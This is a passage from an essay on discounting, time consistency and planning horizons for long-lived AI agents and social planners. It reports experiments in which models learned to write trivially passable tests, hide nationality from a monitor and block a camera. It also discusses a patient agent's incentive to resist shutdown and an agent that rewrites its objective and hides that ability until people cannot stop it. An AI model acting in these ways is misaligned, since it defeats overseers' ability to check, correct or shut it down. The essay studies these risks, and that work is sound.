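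The drawback of a short horizon is that the agent gives no weight to what it leaves behind. A ten-thousand-year project run on monthly contracts would have 120,000 end dates, and at each one the agent would have no reason to leave the machinery in working order. The principal (the person or institution the agent acts for) could reward it for the state of the machinery on the last day of each contract, but somebody would have to estimate what that state was worth for the future.

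A low γ avoids the sudden change at the end. An agent that acts once a second and has an effective horizon of one day needs a γ of about 0.99999. It would give up at most about a day's reward to avoid shutdown, so people only have to ensure that tampering would lose it more than that. But it would neglect any investment whose benefits take months to arrive. Distant rewards keep a tiny positive weight, about 10⁻¹³ after a month. This is harmless if the reward per step is limited, but without a limit, a large enough distant reward could outweigh everything the agent might earn today.

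### Leaving the long run to an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep long-run judgement while removing the agent's own long horizon. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that raise the whole discounted return. Under MONA, training favours an action according to

immediate reward + approval,

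where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Mathematically, this is the same as setting γ to 0 and adding the approval to the reward. The overseer can be a person, another model or even a lengthy research project, but must judge the action without seeing its actual results.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when it acts, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

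They tested the method in three settings, each built so that an agent could earn a high reward through a multi-step plan its designers didn't want. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

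In another setting, the same kind of model decided on loan applications. The applicant's nationality helped to predict repayment, but a monitor checked the model's notes to keep it from using this information. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its notes in a form that the monitor missed. In the last setting, a camera watched an agent push blocks into a hole on a simple grid. The designers wanted the agent to stop after one block, but ordinary training led it to block the camera and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented the unwanted plan in all three settings, without making the overseer any better at detecting it. Approval worked well even when it was somewhat inaccurate, but the unwanted plans could return if approval depended on the actual results of the agent's actions.

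The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the longer task was a toy, so the experiments tested nothing close to a plan that lasts for years. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, including good ones, and this drawback grows with the agent's ability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the harm such systems can do is still limited.

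For very long plans, MONA has an advantage over a low γ alone because the overseer can consider effects beyond the agent's horizon. If the overseer approves thicker canisters for a waste store to protect people living in the year 12,000, the agent will choose them, even though its own objective ends with the approval. However, the plan accounts for the distant future only as well as the overseer does.

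### Preferences only between futures of equal length

The patience theorem also doesn't apply to agents that violate its completeness condition. Thorstad describes work in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent still prefers Invest to Steady and Steady to Grab, since all three last two days. It has no preference between any of them and Shutdown, and improving one of the options doesn't create a preference. Without such a preference the proof can't begin, so the agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter life.

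This isn't really a short horizon. Among futures that all last ten thousand years, the agent can be perfectly patient.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grids, where a button could delay the end of the game. They wanted the agents to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and then to collect as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

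Thorstad objects that the first of these aims makes the agents much less useful. Suppose the best short game yields one coin and the best long game a thousand. An agent that chooses between them at random, with equal probability, collects about 500 coins on average, and gets a perfect score because it does as well as possible at each length. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect a thousand. The loss has no upper limit, since the agent would still choose at random if the long game offered a million coins. A robot trained this way might make no special effort to recharge its battery, if running out of power ended the game as a shutdown does.

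Thorstad thinks this loss is too large to accept while the danger that short horizons guard against remains uncertain. That seems right for a coin-collecting robot, but losing half of an agent's output may be acceptable if the agent could outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it. Developers could recover some of the loss by letting people decide when to extend a task.

### When the principal looks further ahead than the agent

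Every design that really shortens an agent's horizon creates a gap between how much the agent and its principal value the future. Suppose an agent manages a water supply that is worth one unit a year. It can gain one extra unit now by pumping harder, with a 1% chance of ruining the supply forever. With an effective horizon of ten years, the agent values the supply at about 10 units, so the expected loss is 0.1 units and it pumps harder. If the principal discounts only for a hazard rate of 0.001% a year, the supply is worth about 100,000 units to the principal and the expected loss is 1,000. The agent would accept a risk of ruin of up to 10% for the extra unit, while the principal would accept at most 0.001%.

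A short horizon also weakens deterrence. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and could gain 5 more by breaking a rule, but its operators would certainly catch it and shut it down at the next step. At γ = 0.5, the agent values the reward it would lose to shutdown at only 1 unit, so it breaks the rule. At γ = 0.9, it values that reward at 9 units, so it obeys. This future reward, worth γ/(1−γ), gives a patient agent a reason to resist shutdown, but also a reason to avoid provoking it and to keep bargains that benefit it later. Deterrence works only while the operators can still shut the agent down.

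The principal can correct the agent's choice about the water supply without lengthening its horizon. A penalty of 100,000 units for ruining the supply, applied immediately, would make the agent as cautious as the principal. An overseer could also refuse to approve the pumping. Both remedies require someone to foresee the danger. If the pumping also slowly poisoned a lake that nobody had considered, the agent would count at most the first ten years or so of the damage.

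## Whether an endless future can be planned without discounting

An overseer can look further ahead than the agent it supervises, but someone has to decide how far. If the overseer sets δ to zero and sets no final year, Project B, which yields one unit of welfare a year forever after ten thousand years, has infinite value. A project that yields two units a year from the same date also has infinite value, so a planner who compares totals can't prefer it to Project B.

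Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, distinguish a weak and a strong argument for discounting in Arrow's lectures. The weak argument is that without discounting, people would have to save too much. The strong argument is that refusing to discount an endless future leads to a logical inconsistency, which would be a problem even if people were willing to save that much.

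### Totals that never settle

We can write a plan as a stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₜ is welfare in year t. Compare (1,0,1,0,…), in which good and bad years alternate forever, with (0,1,0,1,…), which starts with a bad year. Both totals grow without limit, so they can't rank the two plans. Subtracting one running total from the other doesn't help either, because the difference goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and never settles.

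Discounting makes both totals finite. At γ = 0.99 they are 50.25 and 49.75, so the first stream ranks higher, but only because its good years come earlier.

Although addition fails, a planner might still rank streams in some other way without discounting. Economists therefore listed conditions that any sensible ranking should meet and asked whether one ranking could meet them all.

### Koopmans's conditions

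Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions on preferences over an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. He later proved a sharper version, which Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out. Here x₁, x₂, … stand for consumption, and the planner can rank any two streams that stay within finite limits. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

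- Continuity: a tiny change in every year's consumption can't drastically change a stream's place in the ranking.
- Sensitivity: there is at least one case in which changing only the first year makes a stream better or worse.
- Independence: the ranking of what happens in the first year or two doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, and the ranking of later years doesn't depend on the first.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first year, deleting that year and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
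- Monotonicity: a stream with at least as much consumption in every year is at least as good.

Any ranking that meets all five orders streams by the size of

(1 − γ)[u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …],

where u never falls as consumption rises and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The conditions say nothing else about γ, so it could be 0.9 or 0.999999999.

Continuity rules out γ = 1. Suppose utility u equals consumption, and one stream gives a single good year, (1,0,0,…), while another gives a small benefit ε every year, (ε,ε,ε,…). Without discounting, the second stream ranks higher for every ε above zero, because the small benefits eventually add up to more than 1. At ε = 0 it ranks lower, so an arbitrarily small change in ε reverses the ranking. At γ = 0.99, the second stream ranks higher only if ε is above 0.01.

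Stationarity also conflicts with a strong form of equal treatment. Suppose we call (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…) equally good, since each turns into the other when neighbouring years trade places. Putting a 0 in front of both gives (0,1,0,1,…) and (0,0,1,0,1,0,…), which stationarity says are still equally good. It follows that (1,0,1,0,…) is only as good as (0,0,1,0,1,0,…), although it is better in the first year and the same in all the others. Lauwers gives a slightly longer version of this argument.

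Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations alike, but gave it up because of the conflict. Lauwers quotes him as saying that denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption is "perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Chichilnisky and colleagues think he meant the argument to apply only to a single consumer's preferences, not to those of someone choosing for society.

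### Equal treatment, efficiency and continuity

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined how far such conditions force a planner to be impatient. His best-known result drops stationarity and independence and asks for equal treatment directly. Writing x ≻ y for "x is better than y" and x ~ y for "x and y are equally good", the conditions are:

- Finite anonymity (equal treatment): if y is x with the welfare of two years swapped, then x ~ y.
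- Strong Pareto (efficiency): if x is at least as high as y in every year and higher in at least one, then x ≻ y.
- Continuity: if streams x¹, x², x³, … are all at least as good as y, and their largest difference from x in any single year shrinks to zero, then x is at least as good as y. The same holds with "at most as good".

No complete ranking meets all three conditions. To see why, suppose a stream x has welfare 0 in year 1, followed by an endless series of sequences that rise from 0 to 1, each in smaller steps than the last: 0, 1, then 0, ½, 1, then 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, and so on. Let x* be the same stream with year 1 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, x* ≻ x.

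We can come as close as we like to x* by rearranging x. In the staircase with a thousand steps, we move the top value of 1 to year 1 and put year 1's 0 at the bottom. Each year on the staircase then moves down one step and loses a thousandth of a unit. By finite anonymity, the rearranged stream is exactly as good as x, yet it differs from x* by at most a thousandth in any year. Finer staircases shrink this difference towards zero, so by continuity x* ~ x, which contradicts strong Pareto.

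The obvious condition to give up is continuity, which Lauwers calls controversial because whether a ranking is continuous depends on how one measures the distance between streams. Dropping it isn't enough if the planner wants to give each plan a numerical score. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no function W can give every stream a number, with W(x) > W(y) exactly when x ≻ y, and satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

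The reason is that such a score would require more non-overlapping gaps on the number line than can exist. Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number z between 0 and 1, we define a stream of years in which year n is good if the nth fraction is below z, and bad otherwise. A higher z keeps all these good years and adds infinitely many. If we turn one bad year in z's stream into a good one, its score rises, leaving a gap between the old score and the new one. The improved stream is still worse than the stream of any higher z, because we can swap the improved year with one of the higher stream's extra good years without changing the score, and the higher stream still has more good years. The gaps for different values of z therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there can be no more gaps than fractions. But there is a gap for every z,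 and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

### A ranking nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist if the planner requires neither continuity nor scores. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches the proof. The first step ranks one stream above another if rearranging finitely many of its years can make it at least as high in every year and higher in at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. Svensson fills in the missing comparisons with the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that allows infinitely many choices at once without any rule for making them.

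Zame proves that the usual axioms of set theory, even with a weaker choice axiom that suffices for nearly all of formal economics, don't establish that such a ranking exists, and that nobody can describe one explicitly. He also claimed that almost all pairs of streams must be equal or unranked. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to the paper, gives a counterexample in which almost all pairs are strictly ranked. It confirms his results about existence and description.

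Lauwers (2009) independently reached the same conclusion in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, for streams made up only of zeros and ones. Any endless list of dates can be used to define two streams that take turns being good, switching at each date on the list. A complete ranking sorts all such lists into two groups, according to whether it puts the second stream above the first. Lauwers shows that some dates can be removed from any list to leave an endless list that falls into the other group. Mathematicians already knew that nobody can construct such a sorting without the axiom of choice. In his view, the ranking exists but nobody will ever find it.

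An engineer can't program a ranking that has no explicit description, so software meant to compare all conceivable endless streams must leave some pairs unranked, treat some dates unequally or ignore some improvements. A planner that compares only a few well-behaved plans may never have to rank a pair that causes this problem.

### When no plan is best

Even a planner who can rank all the available plans may find that none of them is best. Suppose a fund grows by 2% a year, the planner can spend it only once, and the welfare it buys is proportional to its size. It buys 1 unit now, 7.2 units in a century and about 400 million units in a thousand years. Spending in any given year is worse than waiting one more year, so a planner with no discount rate never spends the money, which is the worst plan of all. (Arguments for waiting until the universe is colder have a similar form.)

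A positive discount rate doesn't always prevent endless waiting. The planner keeps waiting unless the rate on welfare is above about 1.98%, the continuous equivalent of the fund's growth. A small rate is enough only if the gain from waiting has a limit. For example, a wine might be worth T/(T+1) units if people open it after T years, so that it always improves but never reaches 1. They should open it after about ten years at a discount rate of 1%, after about 31 years at 0.1%, after about a hundred years at 0.01%, and never at zero.

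The problem also arises without growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes David Gale's example of a cake that neither grows nor spoils. If extra cake matters less the more a generation already has, equal shares are ideal, but over an endless future equal shares are all zero. Suppose welfare is the square root of the amount eaten. Dividing the cake equally over ten thousand years gives a total of 100, dividing it over a million years gives 1,000, and there is no best division. With discounting at γ = 0.999, there is a best plan, in which the first year gets 0.2% of the cake and year 10,000 gets two billionths of the first year's share.

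Ramsey avoided discounting in some of these cases by assuming that welfare has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and having the planner minimise the total shortfall from it. If welfare starts 10 units below Bliss and the gap closes by 2% a year, the shortfalls add up to 500, which the planner can compare with the total for another plan. If the gap after t years is 10/t, the sum is infinite again. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, used the same method for a growing population, replacing Bliss with a steady growth path. The method works only if the plans worth considering all approach the same level quickly, and it doesn't help with the cake problem, where consumption has to approach zero.

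### The overtaking criterion

The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead of final ones. Plan x is better than plan y if, from some year onwards, x's running total stays ahead. Project A yields its fifty units in the first fifty years, and project B overtakes it in year 10,051. The project that yields two units a year overtakes B as soon as both begin to produce. The planner uses no discount rate, so every date counts equally.

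The first drawback is that some pairs of streams remain unranked. One such pair is (1,0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1,…) and (0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0,0,…). The first stream's total is ahead by 1 after the first year, behind by 1 after the third, ahead by 1 again after the fifth, and so on forever.

The criterion also comes in several versions, which give different results for our original pair. The version Zame describes requires a lead that eventually stays above some fixed positive amount, so it can't rank (1,0,1,0,…) against (0,1,0,1,…). The version in Lauwers's survey requires only that the first stream is never behind in the long run and keeps returning to the lead, so it ranks (1,0,1,0,…) higher. Lauwers regards this ranking as a form of impatience. The looser version also ranks (1,0,0,…) above (½,¼,⅛,…), although both add up to 1.

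*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no scoring function reproduces the overtaking ranking, so a computer can't apply the ranking to all streams by giving each a number and choosing the highest. There may also be no clear winner, because a path can be "optimal" if no other path overtakes it, even if it isn't better than every other path (HET Website, *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*). Overtaking also doesn't prevent endless postponement, since it ranks spending the fund in any year below spending it a year later.

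### Long-run averages

An average is easier to calculate. It is the sum of the values of the first n years divided by n, in the limit as n grows. Both (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…) average ½, so it makes no difference whether the good years come first or second. Theorists also use this measure for reinforcement learning agents that never stop, as Turner and colleagues did in their result on shutdown.

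However, the long-run average ignores everything that happens in any finite stretch of time. Ten thousand years at 0 followed by 1 forever has a long-run average of 1, the same as 1 from the start. This violates strong Pareto so severely that the average can't be the whole objective for a ten-thousand-year plan, because nothing that happens during the plan affects it unless the effects last forever. A plan that delivers the fund's single payment has an average of 0, no matter when the payment is made.

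Ranking plans by their long-run average can also lead to endless postponement. If an agent could start earning 1 unit a year forever, putting off the start by a year wouldn't lower its average. It could therefore delay every year, without any single delay being a mistake by this standard, and end up with an average of 0. A designer could use overtaking to break ties between plans with equal averages, which would favour an earlier start but leave some pairs of plans unranked.

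### Adding the far end back

The planner could instead accept Koopmans's result and choose a very small discount rate. Lauwers gives an example where this doesn't protect the future. People can harvest a forest sustainably, which gives them 0.25 units of welfare in every period. Or they can hold back for n periods, getting 0.1 units in each, then cut at full capacity for n more, getting 1 unit in each, and leave nothing afterward. The discounted formula gives the sustainable plan a score of 0.25 and the destructive plan a score of up to 0.3025, reached when γⁿ is about 0.45.

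If each period is a year, people who discount at 1% destroy the forest after about 160 years. At 0.1% it lasts about 1,600 years, and at 0.01% about 16,000. A lower rate delays the destruction, but no constant positive rate prevents it when these are the only options.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this kind of ranking a dictatorship of the present. She proposed scoring a plan partly by its discounted total and partly by the level it settles at in the very long run. If the second part gets a fifth of the weight, the sustainable plan still scores 0.25 and the other plan's score falls to 0.242, so the plan that preserves the forest ranks higher.

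The mixture gives almost no weight to the years between the near future and the final state of civilisation, so it protects the people living in those years far less than it protects the final state. Suppose the discounted part uses a rate of 1% a year, and a disaster lasts from year 2,000 to year 12,000 before everything recovers. The discounted part gives those ten thousand years about two billionths of its weight, and the long-run part gives them none.

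### Horizons that grow with age

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, requires only that the weights have a finite sum, so they needn't fall by the same percentage at every step. For example, step t can have a weight of 1/(t(t+1)), which gives ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on. At step k, the weights still to come add up to 1/k, and half of that falls within the next k steps. An agent using these weights therefore looks about as far ahead as it has already run, so after ten thousand years it looks about ten thousand years ahead.

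A horizon that grows with age suits an agent that first has to learn about its world, because the agent can correct early mistakes and its horizon eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Hutter proved in 2006 that if the long-run average reward settles at some value and the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then the discounted value of future rewards settles at the same value, provided it is rescaled at each step so that the remaining weights add up to 1. This can fail with a constant discount factor γ. For the rewards (1,0,1,0,…) and γ = 0.5, the rescaled value alternates forever between ⅔ and ⅓, while the average reward settles at ½.

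The agent still doesn't treat all times equally. If each step lasts a year, the year ten thousand years ahead has about a fifty-millionth of the first year's weight at the start. That is far more than a 1% discount rate would give it. But the decisions that matter most for the distant future may come early, while the agent's horizon is short. Restarting the agent would shorten its horizon again.

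### A finite but uncertain end

Chichilnisky and colleagues defend a different answer to Arrow's strong argument. They set no limit on how long the future may last, but assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit. Expected total welfare is then finite for every plan, so a planner who discounts welfare only for the risk of extinction can use it to rank all plans.

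The expected total can be infinite even if extinction is certain. If a civilisation that reaches year t has a 1/(t+1) chance of ending that year, its chance of surviving through year t is also 1/(t+1). It ends with probability one, but its expected length is infinite. If the chance of ending is instead 2/(t+2), the expected number of completed years is one. Whether the expected total is finite therefore depends on how quickly the hazard rate falls, which we know little about.

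An uncertain hazard rate makes this worse, because the chance of surviving into the distant future depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate. If the planner gives even a tiny probability to a rate of exactly zero, the expected length of the future is infinite, and the problem of planning for an endless future without discounting returns.

### The reply from a finite universe

Perhaps none of this matters for real planners, because physics makes the usable future finite. If current cosmology is right, the expansion of the universe leaves only a finite amount of matter and energy within reach, and people or machines can use it only once. If there is a last year T, the undiscounted total is finite, so it can rank every plan. It also gives all dates equal weight and rises with every improvement. It is continuous, because changing each year's value by up to ε changes the total by at most ε ×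 T.

The impossibility theorems all assume streams without a last year, so a planner who is sure there will be a last year can keep δ at zero without contradiction. This is a good answer to the claim that discounting is logically required.

The practical difficulties remain even if the future is finite. If the usable future lasts a trillion years, a trillionth of a unit in every year outweighs almost any single year's welfare. The planner with the fund now has a best plan, which is to spend nothing until the last year. The cake is cut into a trillion equal slices. These plans are coherent, but people would have much the same reasons to reject them as in the endless case, and each depends on knowing how long the usable future will last.

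Ramsey's reason for not setting a final year is also still somewhat convincing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a planner who stops counting at a chosen date has to decide what to leave behind in case the world continues. To value what is left, the planner has to consider the years after that date, so they enter the plan anyway. Using probabilities of survival handles this problem better than setting a fixed end date.

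The reply also requires more confidence in physics than most physicists would claim. If a planner thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the future is endless and multiplies that chance by an infinite total, the result is still infinite and the original problem returns. A ceiling on total value, like the one that limited the influence of tiny chances of vast futures, would solve this. But (1,1,1,…) and (2,2,2,…) would then both reach the ceiling and count as equally good, so the planner would keep scores and equal treatment but give up strong Pareto. For a planner who expects the future to end, that loss arises only in the unlikely case that it doesn't. This is easier to accept than a δ of 1%, which gives the year 12,000 almost no weight in every case.

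## Whether a planner will keep to its own plan

A planner that can rank every available plan may still not carry out the best one. Whoever is in charge in year 10, year 100 or year 5,000 of a ten-thousand-year plan can reconsider it, so it must still look attractive to them. An agent is time-consistent if, having learned nothing new, it still wants to carry out the plan it made earlier.

### Weights that depend on delay

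Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, giving an outcome d years away a weight of 1/(1+0.1d). It can have 100 units in year 10 or 160 units in year 20.

| Year in which the agent compares them | Value of 100 in year 10 | Value of 160 in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 53 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 67 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 |

The agent plans to wait for the larger sum, changes its mind after about three years and four months, and takes the 100 in year 10. Only the delays have changed. Many people choose similarly. They would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

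Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that always avoids such reversals. The example shows why. Seen from year 0, year 20 has two thirds of the weight of year 10. Seen from year 10, it has only half. For the two views to agree, the weight for a delay of 20 years has to be the square of the weight for 10 years. More generally, the weight w has to satisfy

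w(a + b) = w(a) × w(b)

for any two delays a and b, and among smooth curves only exponential ones do. (Giving every date the same weight also passes, as exponential discounting at a rate of zero.) An exponential agent with a discount rate below 4.7% prefers the 160 units in every year up to year 10, and one with a higher rate always prefers the 100.

Hyperbolic weights are tempting for long plans because they combine ordinary impatience about next year with real concern for the distant future. If a benefit d years away has a weight of 1/(1+0.1d), a benefit 10,000 years away has a weight of about one thousandth. An exponential agent equally impatient about next year would give it a weight of about 10⁻⁴¹⁴.

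However, the hyperbolic agent may never act on its concern. Suppose a waste store needs one repair, which would reduce welfare by 100 units if done now, and this loss grows by 6% for each year of delay. By the agent's own weights, the best plan is to do the repair in seven years. A year later, the best plan is again to do it in seven years. After a century of such delays, the repair is still planned for seven years ahead, and the loss from doing it immediately has grown 339-fold.

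Time-inconsistent preferences can arise from a reasonable kind of concern. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being in all future periods, not just their enjoyment at each moment, and that anyone who does so is time-inconsistent. The same can happen between generations. Suppose each generation gives its children's overall welfare a weight of 0.45, its grandchildren's 0.45², and so on. The grandchildren then count twice, once directly and once through the children's concern for them. The resulting weights on each generation's own enjoyment, starting with ours, are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and so on. We would therefore want our children to give our grandchildren's enjoyment 90% of the weight they give their own (0.405/0.45), but they will give it only 45%.

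### Weights fixed to dates

Strotz distinguishes two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. The weight he gives to drinking champagne on September 26 might depend on how far away that date is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. A weight based on distance changes as the date approaches, but one based on the birthday doesn't.

Lattimore and Hutter turned this distinction into a general test in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). They let an agent use a different list of weights at each age. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for the dates still to come, every later list is the original one multiplied by some positive number. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans.

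Weights fixed to dates can therefore fall at any pace. Suppose the agent uses 1/(1+0.1t), where t is the number of years since 2026. In 2036, it still gives the 100 units available that year a weight of ½ and the 160 units available in 2046 a weight of ⅓, so it waits. Hutter's weights of 1/(t(t+1)), which make an agent's horizon grow with its age, pass the test for the same reason. The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on its starting date. A second agent that used the same formula but started counting in 2036 would take the 100 units.

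A short-horizon agent also fails the test if its window moves forward with it, though an agent with a fixed end date is consistent. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that can collect a reward of ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next one, waiting always looks slightly better, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially eventually collects. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and that this rarely seems to hurt their play, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

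### Falling rates and learning

An unknown hazard rate also makes the discount rate fall with delay, as in Weitzman's argument, but it need not cause reversals. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites work by Sozou showing that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate can produce hyperbolic discounting. For example, if a machine's constant daily chance of survival is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, its chance of surviving t days is 1/(1+t).

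*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies that formula to an agent that can have 16 units on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. But if the weights are survival chances, surviving until Tuesday is evidence that the machine is reliable. Its chance of lasting until Wednesday is now ⅔ rather than ½, so the 30 units are worth 20 and the agent waits as planned. After k days, the survival chances are (1+k)/(1+t), which are the original weights multiplied by 1+k.

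The same is true over millennia. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the yearly hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and that a planner can choose between 100 units in year 1,000 and 120 in year 1,100. It now values them at 45 and 54, so it plans to wait for the 120. If civilisation reaches year 1,000, a planner that has learned from this survival that the lower rate is more likely values them at 100 and 119, and keeps to the plan. A planner that goes back to equal odds values them at 100 and 81, and abandons it.

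A government that reapplies a falling schedule of discount rates without having learned anything new makes the same mistake. Under the standard schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended for the UK, officials would now prefer 102.7 units in year 41 to 100 in year 40, because the rate for that period is 2.5%. If their successors applied the same schedule afresh in year 40, they would discount the extra year at 3% and choose the 100 units in year 40.

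### What an agent can do about its later self

An agent with inconsistent preferences may make a new plan whenever the old one stops looking best. Economists call such an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this. Suppose our hyperbolic agent can also take 51 units immediately. If it is naive, it refuses, because it expects to wait for the 160 units, which are worth 53 to it now. But in year 10 it takes the 100 units instead, which are worth only 50 by its original weights.

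A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will do and takes the 51. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a game in which each time step has its own player, and the agent works backwards from the last player's choice. They prove that a stable solution exists under fairly general conditions, but there can be several. For the agent with the two-step window, one solution is to collect at the first odd-numbered step, for a reward of ½, and another is to collect at the first even-numbered step, for a reward of ⅔. They consider this another reason to give agents consistent weights from the start.

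Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, usually do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next. But this bound grows with the number of steps, and they give an example that comes close to it. If the weights changed by a total of 0.001 at each yearly review, the loss over ten thousand years could reach about ten good years.

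The agent could also bind its later self. Strotz's examples include joining the army and joining savings clubs that pay little interest. Our agent would sacrifice up to about 3 units now to guarantee that it waits for the 160. By year 10, however, it would sacrifice up to 20 units to escape, so the commitment has to withstand a stronger incentive than the one that led the agent to make it.

An AI system might more simply change its own objective. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent with weights of 1/(1+t), where t is the delay. It could replace them with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. Each date's weight is then fixed, so the relative weights of any two dates never change. The agent changes its objective to protect its present plan, whereas theorists often expect a capable agent to protect its objective from change.

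Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not do this, at least at first. Its developers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It might instead control its later self by leaving it with less intelligence or information. It might hide its ability to change until people can no longer stop it. If it is competing for resources, even a brief delay might set it back too far. Relativity also complicates any formula based on elapsed time, since a copy that travelled near the speed of light would return younger than the original and with different discount weights.

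An agent that binds its later self to a plan may also prevent the people in charge from changing it, even if they have discovered a mistake. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often mainly because of uncertainty, which makes them value being able to choose later. That reason is much stronger over ten thousand years than over a working life. Miller and Yampolskiy recommend that programmers who can choose an agent's objective make it time-consistent. This removes time inconsistency as a motive for self-binding, but not the need to correct the objective.

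### The 2017 experiments

Lamont, Hutter and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in a small simulated environment. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required passing up the small one six times in a row. The agent knew the rules and planned by simulating possible futures. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always working towards the large one earned 33,000. The researchers recorded a reversal whenever the agent's action differed from what it had planned one step earlier.

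Exponential agents never reversed their plans. They took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, worked towards the large one when γ was 0.6 or more, and switched erratically between the two at 0.5. The hyperbolic agents had weights of 1/(1+κd), with κ between 1 and 3, and only the one with κ = 1.8 reversed its plans. At every step, it planned to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the large one, so it never started. The others didn't reverse their plans because they always valued one option clearly more than the other.

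The researchers also tried power discounting, which gives step t of the agent's life a weight of t^(−β), with β = 1.01. This agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one occasionally, and finally always pursued it. It earned 15,412 in total and never reversed a plan. It could become more far-sighted without reversing its plans because each step's weight was fixed from the start. Step 156 always had about 96% of the weight of step 150, so the agent could plan from the start to be patient by step 150.

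These experiments are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it. Under the published formula, the large reward was worth about 164 units after discounting, compared with about 10 for six small rewards, so the power-discounting agent should have worked towards the large reward from the beginning. The search method or the code may explain its early impatience. The paper also reports that hyperbolic agents became more patient as κ rose, although a higher κ should make them less patient.

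Later theory has covered only some of these discount functions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to time-consistent weights that fall faster than exponentially, which leaves out power discounting.

### Objectives built for many people

Even if everyone discounts exponentially, an objective that combines their preferences may be inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per day and make joint decisions by adding up their values. Ten units today are worth 20 to the couple, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose the 10 units. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15 units. When the day arrives, they face the original choice and take the 10 units instead.

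Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem also arises when a planner combines people's preferences in ways other than adding up their utilities. They consider any smooth way of scoring plans that follows everyone's preference when all agree. If the score also ranks plans the same way at any date, and ignores periods in which the plans are identical, it must use one person's discount factor. If everyone's discount factor is different, that person's preferences alone determine the ranking.

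Using an average discount factor fails because it can lead to a choice that everyone in the group opposes. The table shows how much two changes to a three-period plan are worth to people with different discount factors.

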